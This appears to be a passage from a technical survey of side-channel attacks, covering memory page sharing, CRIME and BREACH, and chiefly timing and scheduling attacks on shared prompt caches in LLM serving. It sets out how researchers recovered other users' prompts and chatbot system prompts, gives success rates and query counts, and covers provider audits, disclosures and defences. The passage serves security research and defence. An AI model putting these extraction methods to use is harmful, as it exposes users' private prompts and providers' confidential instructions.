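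The page can belong to a public encryption library and still help reveal a secret key, because software for the AES cipher often looked up values in tables at positions that depended on the key. VMware's *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* acknowledges that researchers had used such timings to determine an AES key on another virtual machine. VMware considered the risk very small because the researchers had used a tightly controlled system with a non-standard configuration, but it still decided to switch off sharing between virtual machines by default. The first release with the new default, an update to ESXi 5.1, came out on 4 December 2014, and updates to other versions followed in early 2015.

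VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings* describes the replacement, in which each virtual machine has a value called a salt. Two machines can share a page only if both their salts and the page's contents match. By default, every machine has a different salt, so ESXi merges duplicate pages only within a single machine. An administrator who trusts a group of machines can give them all the same salt so that they can share pages with each other.

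The change mattered most to customers with many similar machines. The Register's *VMware finds new post-paranoia RAM-saving tricks* (2015) warned that they might need more memory, and VMware noted that its virtual desktop product could fit more machines on each host with sharing turned on. Administrators could restore the old behaviour, but the new default has remained, and VMware's instructions now cover ESXi 8.

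### Compression: CRIME and BREACH

Compression can leak a secret to someone who sees only the length of a message. A compressor replaces repeated text with a short reference to its earlier appearance. If a message contains both a secret and text that an attacker has chosen, it compresses to a shorter length when the two resemble each other. Encryption leaves the length visible, as it does for streamed replies.

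In 2012, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated CRIME, an attack that stole the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. At the time, TLS could compress web traffic as well as encrypt it. The attacker had to watch the victim's network connection and make the victim's browser send requests containing chosen text. Requests compressed better when the chosen text matched more of the cookie, so the attacker could confirm the cookie in small pieces, as in the Tenex password attack. A cookie of 32 hexadecimal characters would take at most 32 × 16 = 512 guesses if every character could be confirmed separately. In practice, the compressor also gives shorter codes to more common characters, which makes some results ambiguous.

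Browser makers switched off compression in TLS, and the current version of the protocol doesn't support it. But websites also compress their pages before TLS encrypts them. In 2013 Yoel Gluck, Neal Harris and Angelo Prado presented BREACH, an attack that applied the same idea to those pages. It works on a page that contains a secret and repeats something from the visitor's request, such as a search term. According to the title of their talk, the attack takes 30 seconds.

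Turning off page compression would stop BREACH but would make much of the web slower. Adding random padding to each response doesn't work, because the attacker can repeat the request and average out the noise, as with random delays in RSA. A better defence is to combine the secret with a fresh random value in every response, so there is no fixed text to match. Since 2016, the web framework Django has done this for the tokens that protect its forms. This method resembles Kocher's blinding, in that the length still varies but no longer depends on anything the attacker can guess.

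HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, also limits the damage because its compression of request headers matches only complete values. Correctly guessing the first half of a cookie therefore doesn't make the request any smaller.

### From stored files to stored prompts

Deduplication is the closest precedent for prompt caching. A serving engine looks up blocks of a prompt by their fingerprints, much as a storage service looks up a file by its hash. In both cases, a customer can observe the saving and use it to test whether someone else has sent the same content. A fixed prompt with a customer's details inserted has the same structure as the bank's form letter.

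The savings from sharing data between customers are similar too. Backups from different Allmydata customers had little in common, as did prompts from different customers in the Alibaba traces. Virtual desktops and agent products are the exceptions, because each customer starts from nearly the same material.

Engineers have also reused the defences. vLLM accepts a salt that works like VMware's, and researchers have proposed random thresholds for prompts. Sun and Xiao calculate that a threshold would limit an attacker's advantage from a single test to about the same small amount as in storage. But an attacker with enough accounts can send a text often enough to push it past the threshold. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send the same text, the speed of other requests in the queue can then reveal that the victim's request hit the cache, whereas an attacker in shared storage has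 no comparable way to watch another customer's uploads.

A match in a storage service can also give an attacker more than one bit of information. *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) showed that someone who knew only a file's hash could gain access to the file itself, because the service treated the hash as evidence of having the file. Prompt caching doesn't have this weakness, because a user has to send the whole text to get a match and receives a faster answer to their own prompt.

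The prompt cache also matches differently. Storage services that work in chunks can recognise a chunk anywhere in a file, whereas a block of a prompt matches only if everything before it matches too. An observer must therefore know the start of a prompt to learn anything about the rest, but can then see how far the match extends and guess the rest in stages, as in CRIME. Researchers have recovered whole prompts this way from shared caches on laboratory servers. Larger blocks make the attack harder because the observer must guess a whole block at once, just as HTTP/2's whole-value rule forces an attacker to guess a whole cookie value.

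A backup may stay in storage for years, so a match shows only that someone has uploaded the file at some point. Prompt caches keep data for much less time, so a match reveals recent activity. This is often more sensitive, but the observer has less time to look for it.

The biggest practical difference is how much benefit a provider gives up to hide a match. A storage service can make every customer upload every file and remove the duplicates afterwards. This saves disk space but not bandwidth, and the files are just as useful to customers. A model provider that hides a cache hit has to delay the reply, which removes much of what the customer wanted from the cache. Sun and Xiao have proved limits on how much of that benefit any provider can pass on without a leak.

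## Recovering prompts from a shared cache in laboratory servers

A shared prompt cache can reveal other users' prompts because the engine reuses stored results only when prompts begin with identical text. A cache hit therefore means that someone using the cache has already sent that exact opening. The attacker's own guesses are also cached, so an attack has to distinguish hits on those guesses from hits on the victim's prompts.

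The amount of text an attacker must guess at once depends on how many tokens the engine matches at a time. SGLang matches single tokens, and vLLM matches blocks of 16. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports blocks of 64 tokens for DeepSeek's service and 128 for OpenAI's. Single-token matching lets an attacker confirm a prompt one token at a time, as in the Tenex password attack. Three of the five attacks described here used SGLang.

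### The order of replies

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues described an attack called PromptPeek. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggested likely next tokens of another user's prompt, and the attacker sent these guesses to the server. By default, the version of SGLang they tested first served the waiting requests with the most text already in the cache. A guess that matched one more token of the prompt than the others therefore moved ahead of them in the queue. The attacker could identify the right guess from the order of the replies, without measuring small delays.

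The server ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Wu and colleagues varied what the attacker knew beforehand:

| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of the text recovered | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template, but not the details a user had filled in | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's details and the reply, but not the template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |
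| Nothing | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |

The percentages are averages over three public collections of 153 to 1,000 prompts each, and they count partly recovered prompts as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions, but only 56 of 180 prompts from PromptBase, an online marketplace. The marketplace prompts were harder to predict because they contained emojis, typos and odd layouts. Only one other user was sending prompts during these tests.

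In one example, an attacker who knew the template for a fitness plan recovered all four details it asked for (the user's gender, age, weight and height) in 60 requests. The average for marketplace templates was 3,115 requests. Both figures exclude the supporting requests that made the change in order visible, so the server received many more. Partial recovery can also do harm. The attack recovered only the first part of a long financial-adviser template, but that part included the user's monthly income and their spending on housing, food and insurance.

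More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, and a few difficult ones accounted for most of the total. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Wu and colleagues found that nouns and words connected to a user's secret were usually harder to recover than words such as "how" and "the". A token the attacker can't guess also ends the attempt, because the attacker needs it to test later tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest adding rare tokens to prompts as a defence. They also suggest having the scheduler ignore small differences in match length, so that an attacker has to guess several tokens at once.

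Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. When the paper appeared, only ByteDance, which employed three of the researchers, had acknowledged the side channel, and the team was discussing a fix with SGLang's developers.

### Timing a single token

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, found the same weakness independently and measured it through the time to first token. Their method doesn't depend on the scheduler's order, but it has to detect a tiny difference in time. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process one token, which takes about 0.045 milliseconds on an A100 running at 312 trillion operations a second. Loading the stored numbers for that token instead takes about 0.35 microseconds, roughly 130 times less. For a model with 70 billion parameters,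 a cache hit on one token saves about 0.45 milliseconds.

Song and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on SGLang and attacked it over a local network. With one measurement, they detected 88% of single-token cache hits, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Repeating the measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.3%.

They then tried to recover the system prompt of a chatbot, which developers often regard as a trade secret. The attack reached 89.0% accuracy on individual tokens and needed an average of 111 queries for each token recovered. It recovered far less than 89% of most prompts' text would suggest if that figure were read as a share of the prompt: in the half of the 200 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of about 12 tokens, the length of a short sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries.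 Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the model that proposed the guesses, which they had trained for only a few hours, and expect a better one to recover more. The test also favored the attacker, because the attacker's training examples came from the same collection as the victims' prompts.

Song and colleagues then simulated a cache that had to match at least four tokens at a time instead of one. The share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, and the average number of queries per token, including failures, rose from 215 to 471. They did not test blocks of 16.

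In September 2024, Song and colleagues reported the issue to SGLang's developers and the main model providers. SGLang's team replied that another group had reported it the same week, and began working with Song's group on a solution.

### Caches that match by meaning

Some services save more work by storing whole answers. A semantic cache converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with those of earlier questions. If an earlier question is similar enough, the cache returns its stored answer without running the language model. A user who asks for comedy film suggestions can therefore get the answer to somebody else's request for a comedy recommendation. GPTCache is a widely used open-source semantic cache.

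A hit in a semantic cache takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so the timing signal is far clearer than with a KV cache. The attacker also doesn't need to reproduce the victim's wording. But a hit shows only that somebody sent a similar prompt, which may not be the one the attacker suspects.

Song and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked for help with a meeting about a named patient's treatment. The attacker wanted to know whether a particular name and illness had appeared together. With one query, the attacker detected 81.4% of the matching requests, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.5%. With five queries, these figures rose to 95.4% and 5.6%. The average false-alarm rates were low partly because half of the non-matching requests had nothing to do with the patient or the illness, and these almost never caused a false alarm. When the user had asked about the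 right patient with a different illness, the false-alarm rate with five queries was 15.2%.

This matters most to an attacker who already has a particular person in mind. Suppose Alice has asked about one of ten equally likely illnesses and the attacker gets a hit for heart disease. With a true-positive rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 15.2%, the chance that the hit is correct is 0.1 × 0.954 / (0.1 × 0.954 + 0.9 × 0.152), or about 41%. That is up from 10% before the hit, but the attacker is still more likely to be wrong than right.

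Zheng and colleagues tried to discover what people had asked a legal advice service that used GPTCache. They trained software on 200,000 legal questions, then used it to search for questions that would trigger a cache hit. It succeeded for 43% of test questions about infringement and for all test questions in three other areas, including traffic accidents. Each area had only about 30 test questions, so the true failure rate in those three could still be around 10%. A success revealed the subject and approximate meaning of a question but not who had asked it.

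Song and colleagues propose replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders before the cache looks for a match. This added about 6 milliseconds to a cache hit that otherwise took 140 milliseconds. The placeholders should hide the link between a named person and an illness, but a hit could still reveal that somebody had asked about the illness.

### Filling in a form before the cache expires

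Zheng and colleagues also attacked the KV cache in vLLM, where an attacker can't confirm one token at a time. Their target was a medical advice application with a six-field form that included age, disease history and symptoms. The application inserts the answers into a hidden prompt, always in the same order. An attacker who uses it gets the same hidden text without having to know it. The researchers' version padded the disease and symptom fields to a fixed length, which kept the later fields in predictable positions. Each field occupied different blocks, so the attacker could test the fields in turn.

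The service ran Llama 2 70B on eight A40 GPUs. With unlimited time and requests, the best method recovered 49% of forms completely, but it needed an average of about 500,000 attempts and nearly 22 hours per form. Providers at the time typically kept cached prompts for five to ten minutes, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a 250,000-token cache. The share of forms recovered completely fell to 12.5%, with an average of about 1,100 attempts.

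Even with these limits, a different guessing method recovered the disease from 62% of forms, but it recovered only 9.5% of forms completely. A baseline that drew random guesses from similar medical records found 45.5% of the diseases, so part of the attack's success comes from some illnesses being common. A more elaborate method, which trained a language model to propose guesses, failed completely within the limits because it needed too many attempts.

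Some stolen prompts can reveal who sent them, and others can be valuable even if the sender stays unknown. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't connect an answer to a person, which they describe as "preventing meaningful use of the stolen data in real-world scenarios". However, Wu and colleagues point out that a banking assistant's template may include the customer's name and account number, and that an attacker may recognise a colleague by the template they use. A law firm's interest in a particular merger could also be valuable to an attacker who never learns which employee sent the document.

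### Better guesses and reuse beyond the opening

The number of guesses these attacks need depends heavily on the model that proposes them. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated the risk because they used general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues trained their own guessing model on public medical and financial text, with extra training on specialist terms that it predicted poorly. These terms are often the sensitive ones, and PromptPeek had used most of its guesses on rare words of this kind.

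The training reduced the average number of requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48 compared with the same model before training. The largest reduction was on a financial dataset with a 3-billion-parameter model, the smallest size tested. The attack still used the order in which SGLang served requests, and it assumed that the attacker knew the victim's field and shared a cache with them. Both assumptions are plausible for a hospital's private system, where the attacker might be a member of staff, but less plausible for a general chatbot.

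All these KV cache attacks have to match a prompt from its first token. This protects people whose prompts begin with private text, even if they later include a public document. Services often search a collection for documents relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. Software such as LMCache can now reuse the stored numbers for such a document wherever it appears. The engine has to recompute some of those numbers because the text before the document has changed, and the time this takes can depend on that text.

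Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called SpliceLeak in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*. They tested it on vLLM with LMCache, using two 7-billion-parameter models and stored chunks of 256 tokens. The attack estimates the length of the victim's private text, then tries to recover the text backwards from the point where the document begins. It assumes that the attacker can identify the document and reach the same machine as the victim.

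Sun and colleagues report recovering ten tokens of hidden text in all 65 attempts, using 63 requests per token. They limited the attack to 21 candidates for each token and made sure that the right one was always among them. The result shows that timing could distinguish right guesses from wrong ones on their server, but not that an attacker could come up with the right guess. They say that free-form text would take far more requests in practice.

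The evidence for the complete attack has other gaps. Recovering the text requires knowing its exact length, but the attacker could measure it only to within about 30 tokens. In another test, the attacker knew the template and chose between five illnesses, again with 100% success. Sun and colleagues explain that guessing the wrong illness broke an ordinary match from the start of the prompt, so this test may not have used the new leak.

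Their proposed defence makes the engine do the same amount of recomputation for every guess. Right guesses went from a median of 104 milliseconds faster than wrong ones to 9 milliseconds slower. They treat this as no signal, although a consistent difference in either direction would still reveal which guesses were right. They also propose padding the private text to a whole number of blocks, and measured the delay at under 5 milliseconds with 16-token blocks, which need an average of 7.5 tokens of padding. The 256-token chunks used in the attack would need an average of 127.5.

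### Conditions outside the laboratory

Wu and colleagues write that an attack like theirs requires a cache that keeps other people's data long enough, users who can observe cache hits, and a service that lets them send many requests with few restrictions. They say the main difference between their laboratory and a public cloud is the difficulty of reaching the right machine, because in a public cloud a guess may go to a GPU that never handled the victim's prompt. They left tests on public clouds to later work.

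Song and colleagues note that routers favouring machines that already hold matching text make it easier for an attacker to reach the victim's machine, because a guess that begins like the victim's prompt may go there automatically. Wang and colleagues add that large providers now pool their caches across machines. Neither development helps an attacker if the provider keeps a separate cache for each customer.

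Busy servers are harder to attack because new requests push the victim's data out of memory. Llama 2 13B takes up about 26 of the A100's 80 gigabytes, and Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly 1 megabyte per token, so there is room for perhaps 50,000 tokens. When the memory filled up, SGLang deleted all cached data except that of requests in progress. In a separate test with simulated traffic, PromptPeek recovered text of stable length with up to 200 users, but the length fell sharply beyond that. With 200 users, the length also began to fall when the GPU had less than 70 gigabytes available.

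Each simulated user sent 40 messages every three hours, so 200 users sent about 44 requests a minute. This is close to the average load on each copy of a model in *SMetric*'s 2026 production traces. The laboratory request rate was therefore not unrealistically low, but agents' prompts can be much longer than chat messages and fill the memory sooner. Wu and colleagues argue that engines can move old data into ordinary memory or onto disk, which would keep the attack effective on an overloaded GPU. Engines now commonly do this, so memory limits offer less protection than they did in the original tests.

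Wu and colleagues' conference slides describe clearing the cache between prompts with one of SGLang's own commands. Their paper gives a more complicated method that uses ordinary requests. Song and colleagues avoided the command because a real attacker probably couldn't use it.

PromptPeek and OptiLeak also need a scheduler that favours cached text. Wu and colleagues defended this choice by saying that it was the only scheduling method designed for cache sharing and that serving requests in order of arrival could lose the benefit of the cache. But all ten engines that Sun and Xiao examined in 2026 serve requests in order of arrival by default, and they can still reuse cached text. Under that default, the order of replies reveals nothing about the cache, so an attacker has to rely on delays or on the cache use that the provider reports.

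Commercial services are most exposed where an attacker already has the text and several users share one account. Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's public service and sent every user's files through the same account, as many applications do. Over an ordinary connection, the attacker identified which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The documents were about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so a cache hit saved far more time than a hit on a single token.

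Recovering unknown text from a live service is much harder. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested OpenRouter, which relays customers' requests to many model providers. They used their own accounts and invented text, and checked the service's reported count of cached tokens instead of timing replies. For 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, one account could detect text that another had sent. Providers usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, but this did not rule out attacks on agent products. All 17 of the published agent instructions in the study, from products such as Claude Code and Cursor, were longer than 1,024 tokens, so an attacker could use them as the known opening of a prompt.

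On one of these live routes, they also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a hidden text. Together the pieces contained 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among four options for each piece, whereas a single token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 152,000 contains about 17 bits. They say that recovering more was difficult because of block sizes, route changes, rate limits, cost, and the problem of telling the victim's data from the attacker's own, and they warn operators not to treat any of these as a security control.

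## The 2024 audit of seventeen commercial model providers

A prompt cache can leak information between customers only if the provider lets them share it. In 2024 it was hard for customers to find out whether they shared a cache, because some companies had announced prompt caching without stating who shared the cache, and others might have been using it without an announcement. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024 by measuring the time to first token from ordinary accounts.

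Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of sharing. With per-user caching, a person's prompt can match only text that the same person sent, so the cache reveals nothing about anyone else. Per-organisation caching lets prompts match text sent by other members of the same company or research group. Gu and colleagues see a slight risk here, since a chief executive may send things that other staff shouldn't know, but the organisation decides who its members are. Global caching lets any customer's prompt match any other customer's text.

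### Detecting a cache from outside

The researchers sent both the victim's and the attacker's prompts. These were long strings of random letters, so almost certainly nobody else had already sent the same text. The researchers collected one set of response times for attacker prompts that began like a prompt the victim had already sent, and another for new prompts. If the service has no cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. A difference too large to be chance therefore shows that the service kept something from the victim's request. The test doesn't require knowing how the provider built its cache.

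Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the cut-off time where the share of replies that arrived sooner differs most between the sets. If 70% of the replies in the first set and 40% of those in the second arrived before that cut-off, the result is 0.30. This is also the advantage of an observer who answers "cached" whenever a reply arrives before the cut-off, so the test measures how well a simple attacker would have done on the same data.

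The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no caching. With n timings in each set and a gap of D, it is roughly e^(−nD²). Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings for each set, so a gap of 0.30 has a p-value of about e^(−22.5), or one in 6 billion. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the provider has no cache.

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the p-value was below one in 100 million. At the threshold of one in 20 used in many scientific fields, about one of the 22 models in the audit's first round would have appeared to use a cache by chance even if none did, and the researchers would have wrongly accused a named company. At one in 100 million, the chance of any such error is about one in 4.5 million. The p-value calculation assumes that the measurements are independent, but a slow spell on a network can delay many replies in a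 row. The researchers took the two kinds of measurement in random order to spread slow spells over both sets, and the strict threshold leaves a margin for any remaining dependence. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) later adopted the same threshold because network timing is noisy.

Tightening the significance threshold from one in 20 to one in 100 million takes only about six times as many measurements for the same gap, because the p-value shrinks exponentially as measurements accumulate. The largest tests of chat models used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each. When Gu and colleagues had several chances to find a difference in the same service, they divided the threshold by the number of chances.

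### Global sharing at seven providers

The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers and global cache sharing at seven: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At the eighth, Anthropic, only members of the same organisation shared a cache, as its documentation already stated.

Five of the seven were sharing a cache for openly available Llama models. The other two, OpenAI and Azure, were sharing one for an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as documented. The audit found no global sharing for any company's proprietary chat model, although it tested only the cheapest recent one from each.

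Gu and colleagues also measured how well the times separated hits from misses, using average precision. Guessing would score about 0.5, since the two sets were the same size, and perfect separation would score 1. Most services scored around 0.8. Replicate scored 1.00, with a p-value of 8.6 × 10^−150, the smallest the test can give with 250 times in each set. Every reply in the first set was therefore faster than every reply in the second. Replicate's times came from the server, so they contained no network noise. More than half of the services reported their own processing times, often in undocumented fields of the reply.

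An ordinary user of the embedding models was probably harder to detect than these scores suggest. The test found global cache sharing in those models only after the simulated victim had sent the same text 25 times. Gu and colleagues suspect that requests went at random to one of several servers with separate caches, so a text sent once would usually have been cached on a different server from the one the attacker reached. Precision was fairly stable for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens but fell towards that of random guessing as prompts got shorter, so a long document was more exposed than a short question. The researchers tried several model sizes on Fireworks and found that larger models were not clearly easier to test than smaller ones.

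### What the cache revealed about an embedding model

The audit provided good evidence about the design of OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI had not published. Chat models are nearly all decoder-only, which means that the numbers computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An embedding model can instead be an encoder, where the numbers for every token depend on the whole text. An encoder can't reuse stored work from an earlier text with the same beginning, because changing even the last word means recomputing everything.

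OpenAI's model did reuse such work. Assuming it was a Transformer, as nearly all current language models are, Gu and colleagues concluded that it was decoder-only. They also checked that changing the end of a text changed the embedding, which ruled out the service returning a stored answer to a similar text.

Keeping customers' caches separate would not have protected this secret, because anyone can run the test on their own prompts. To prevent the leak, a provider would have to turn the cache off or hide its effect on response times, and Gu and colleagues leave that choice to the provider.

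The embedding values also showed signs of caching. When the researchers sent the same text repeatedly, the embeddings that came back unusually fast differed from most of the normal ones by 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number. The researchers suspect that OpenAI stored the KV cache at lower precision than it used for fresh computation. If so, making all replies equally fast might not have hidden the cache hits.

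### What the audit could not show

The timing test missed DeepSeek's prompt cache. The company had announced prompt caching, and its replies reported how many tokens came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they were getting cache hits. But the response times gave a p-value of 0.75. At least nine of the 17 providers were therefore caching prompts, one more than the timing test found. The token counts also confirmed DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate.

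The audit's strict threshold makes it more likely to miss caching. With 250 timings in each set, only a gap of about 0.27 or more gives a p-value below one in 100 million. A cache that gave an observer an advantage of 0.10 would typically produce a p-value of around 0.08, and the audit would not have reported it. The researchers also tested only one or two models from each provider, over a few weeks, from computers in California. OpenAI's two models had different levels of sharing, so a result for one model may not hold for a company's other models.

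Detecting cache sharing is also much easier than reading another user's prompt. Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to recover text one token at a time. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and they could not easily repeat a measurement because the service also cached their guesses. They considered the early laboratory attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to threaten real services, partly because it avoided ordinary network delays and cleared the cache between measurements. But they expected known templates with blanks for personal details to be easier targets, and laboratory results on forms have since supported this.

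In October 2024 the researchers notified every provider where they had detected caching and gave them 60 days before publication. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out in February 2025. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, an audited provider where the test detected no caching. The paper discloses this and states that Together went through the same procedure as the others and saw no results in advance.

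Gu and colleagues recommended per-user caching as the only level of sharing that fully protects privacy, and mentioned delaying cache hits as another possibility. They expected per-user caching to keep much of the benefit of caching, and production traces from Alibaba suggest that it does for most traffic. They also asked providers to publish who shares a cache with whom.

### Providers' cache policies in 2026

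Most large providers now publish this. The table below covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, DeepSeek and Fireworks. The DeepSeek entries draw on its *Context Caching* and *Rate Limit & Isolation*, and the Fireworks entries draw on its *Prompt caching*.

| Provider | Who shares a cache by default | How long the cache lasts | Separating users within one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes on recent models, or 12 hours for a higher price; at most 24 hours | A separate cache key for each customer |
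| Anthropic | One workspace; one organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour for a higher price | Separate workspaces, where the platform supports them |
| Google Cloud | One project | At most 24 hours for automatic caching | Left to the customer, with advice to keep each user's session separate |
| DeepSeek | One account | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use | An optional user identifier |
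| Fireworks | One account on the shared service; everyone using a dedicated deployment | Several minutes to several hours | An optional isolation key |

None of the five providers now describes a cache that unrelated customers share. But most of the boundaries they describe are per-organisation, the audit's middle level, whatever the provider calls them. Gu and colleagues recommended per-user separation, which a business usually has to set up for its own users.

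Since the audit found global cache sharing at Fireworks, the company has started keeping a separate cache for each account on its shared service, citing timing attacks as one reason. On a dedicated deployment, which one customer rents, all requests share a cache by default. Fireworks acknowledges a "minor risk" that somebody could discover a cached prompt from the response time, and leaves it to the customer to set an isolation key. This default is reasonable for a company that uses the deployment internally, but the risk may not be minor for one that serves competing clients from it.

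Microsoft was also among the seven. Its Azure documentation now rules out sharing between subscriptions and limits caching to chat, completion and similar operations. That limit seems to exclude the embedding model in which the audit found the leak.

Caches now last much longer than they did at the time of the audit. In its 2024 launch announcement, OpenAI promised to always remove cached prompts within an hour of their last use. For its newest models, it keeps them for at least half an hour by default, and customers can pay for 12 hours. DeepSeek stores its cache on disk, where it can last for days.

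Providers also differ in where they keep cached data. Anthropic holds its cache only in memory. On some models, Google moves older entries into encrypted long-term storage when memory runs short, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google's customers can turn off the long-term storage or the whole cache. Google now caches by default on supported models, whereas the audit detected no caching for Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024. Caching has probably become more common since the audit, even as providers have restricted who shares a cache.

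### Checking the policies

Few people have tested the promises in these documents, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole audit. Fahey came closest, testing one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts that used the providers directly, but found sharing at all three when requests went through a reseller that merges its customers under one account.

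The direct results vary in strength. At Fireworks, the timing test detected the cache when both requests came from one account, with a p-value of 3.8 × 10^−11, but gave 0.61 for different accounts. This is good evidence that accounts did not share a cache, since the test could detect one within an account. At OpenAI, the timing test failed to detect caching even within one account, although the reported token counts showed that it existed. The timing results therefore can't be used to tell whether accounts shared a cache. The evidence against sharing is that no reply to the second account reported cached tokens.

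Groq's hits within one account were slower on average than its misses, at 766 milliseconds against 460. Between accounts, the p-value was 0.0083, which would have counted as a leak under a conventional threshold of 0.01. None of those replies reported cached tokens, so the result was probably the kind of noise that the strict threshold is meant to exclude.

Fahey tested only two of the seven providers that shared caches globally in 2024, OpenAI and Fireworks. The OpenAI test used GPT-4o mini, which had not shared a cache globally, instead of the embedding model that had. Fireworks is therefore the only one of the seven for which a later published test directly supports the claim that strangers no longer share a cache, and that test covered a different model from the one audited in 2024.

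*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, with additional searches for work on prompt caching. The studies of attacks ran tests on production services more than twice as often as the studies that proposed defences.

Repeating the audit would be easier now, because many providers report the cached-token counts that Sun and colleagues relied on in *KeyPooling*. Sun and colleagues also checked that the account that had sent a text could still get a cache hit on it. Without that check, a miss by another account could mean either that the provider keeps customers' caches separate or that the text was no longer in the cache.

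## Requests computed in the same batch

Customers with separate caches can still share a batch. In each decode step, the engine computes the next token of many replies at once, and the other requests in the batch can change the model's numerical output for any one reply. The cache attacks relied mainly on the speed of a reply, whereas a leak of this kind would appear in the reply's content.

The equations of an ordinary language model treat every request separately, so in principle a reply should be the same whether the model computes it alone or beside a hundred others. Three shortcuts taken for speed can make a reply depend on the rest of the batch. GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch, some compressed models use one scale for every request in the batch, and some mixture-of-experts models make requests compete for a limited number of places in each expert.

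An attacker who changes another customer's reply may learn nothing about that customer's prompt, because the engine still sends each reply only to its owner. To read the prompt, the attacker must find something in their own reply that varies with it. On ordinary servers, requests routinely change other replies in the same batch slightly, but researchers have demonstrated reading another customer's text only in models that they had altered.

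### The order of addition

Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of operations for each token, so there are many chances for the rounding to differ.

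The order of the additions changes with batch size because a GPU spreads its work over many cores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that a large batch gives every core enough to do, so one core can add up all the numbers in a request's list. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the GPU splits each list between several cores and then adds their partial results. Suppose the list is 1,000, 4, 4, 4 and each sum is rounded to three significant digits. One core adding from left to right gets 1,000. Two cores that take half the list each get 1,000 and 8, which add up to 1,010 after rounding.

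Such a difference usually has no visible effect. It changes the reply only when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely and the rounding reverses their order. The model then continues from the new token, so the rest of the reply can also change.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment that shows how often identical requests get different replies. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, set to choose the most probable token every time so that chance should have played no part. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

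A model server can give different replies to the same request because the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. If it received the same set of requests twice, it would return the same replies twice. Many engineers had blamed the variation on GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the cause, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same numbers each time.

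Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that the rounding differences come from the way the GPU adds up a request's own numbers, not from the values in neighbouring requests. This limits what an observer could learn. The batch's shape depends on when requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how far their replies have got, so an observer might infer something about how busy the server is, which queueing delays already reveal. Rounding violates strict noninterference but not Sun and Xiao's narrower version, which protects only the content of requests. Nobody appears to have recovered another user's text from rounding differences.

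### Code that gives the same answer in any batch

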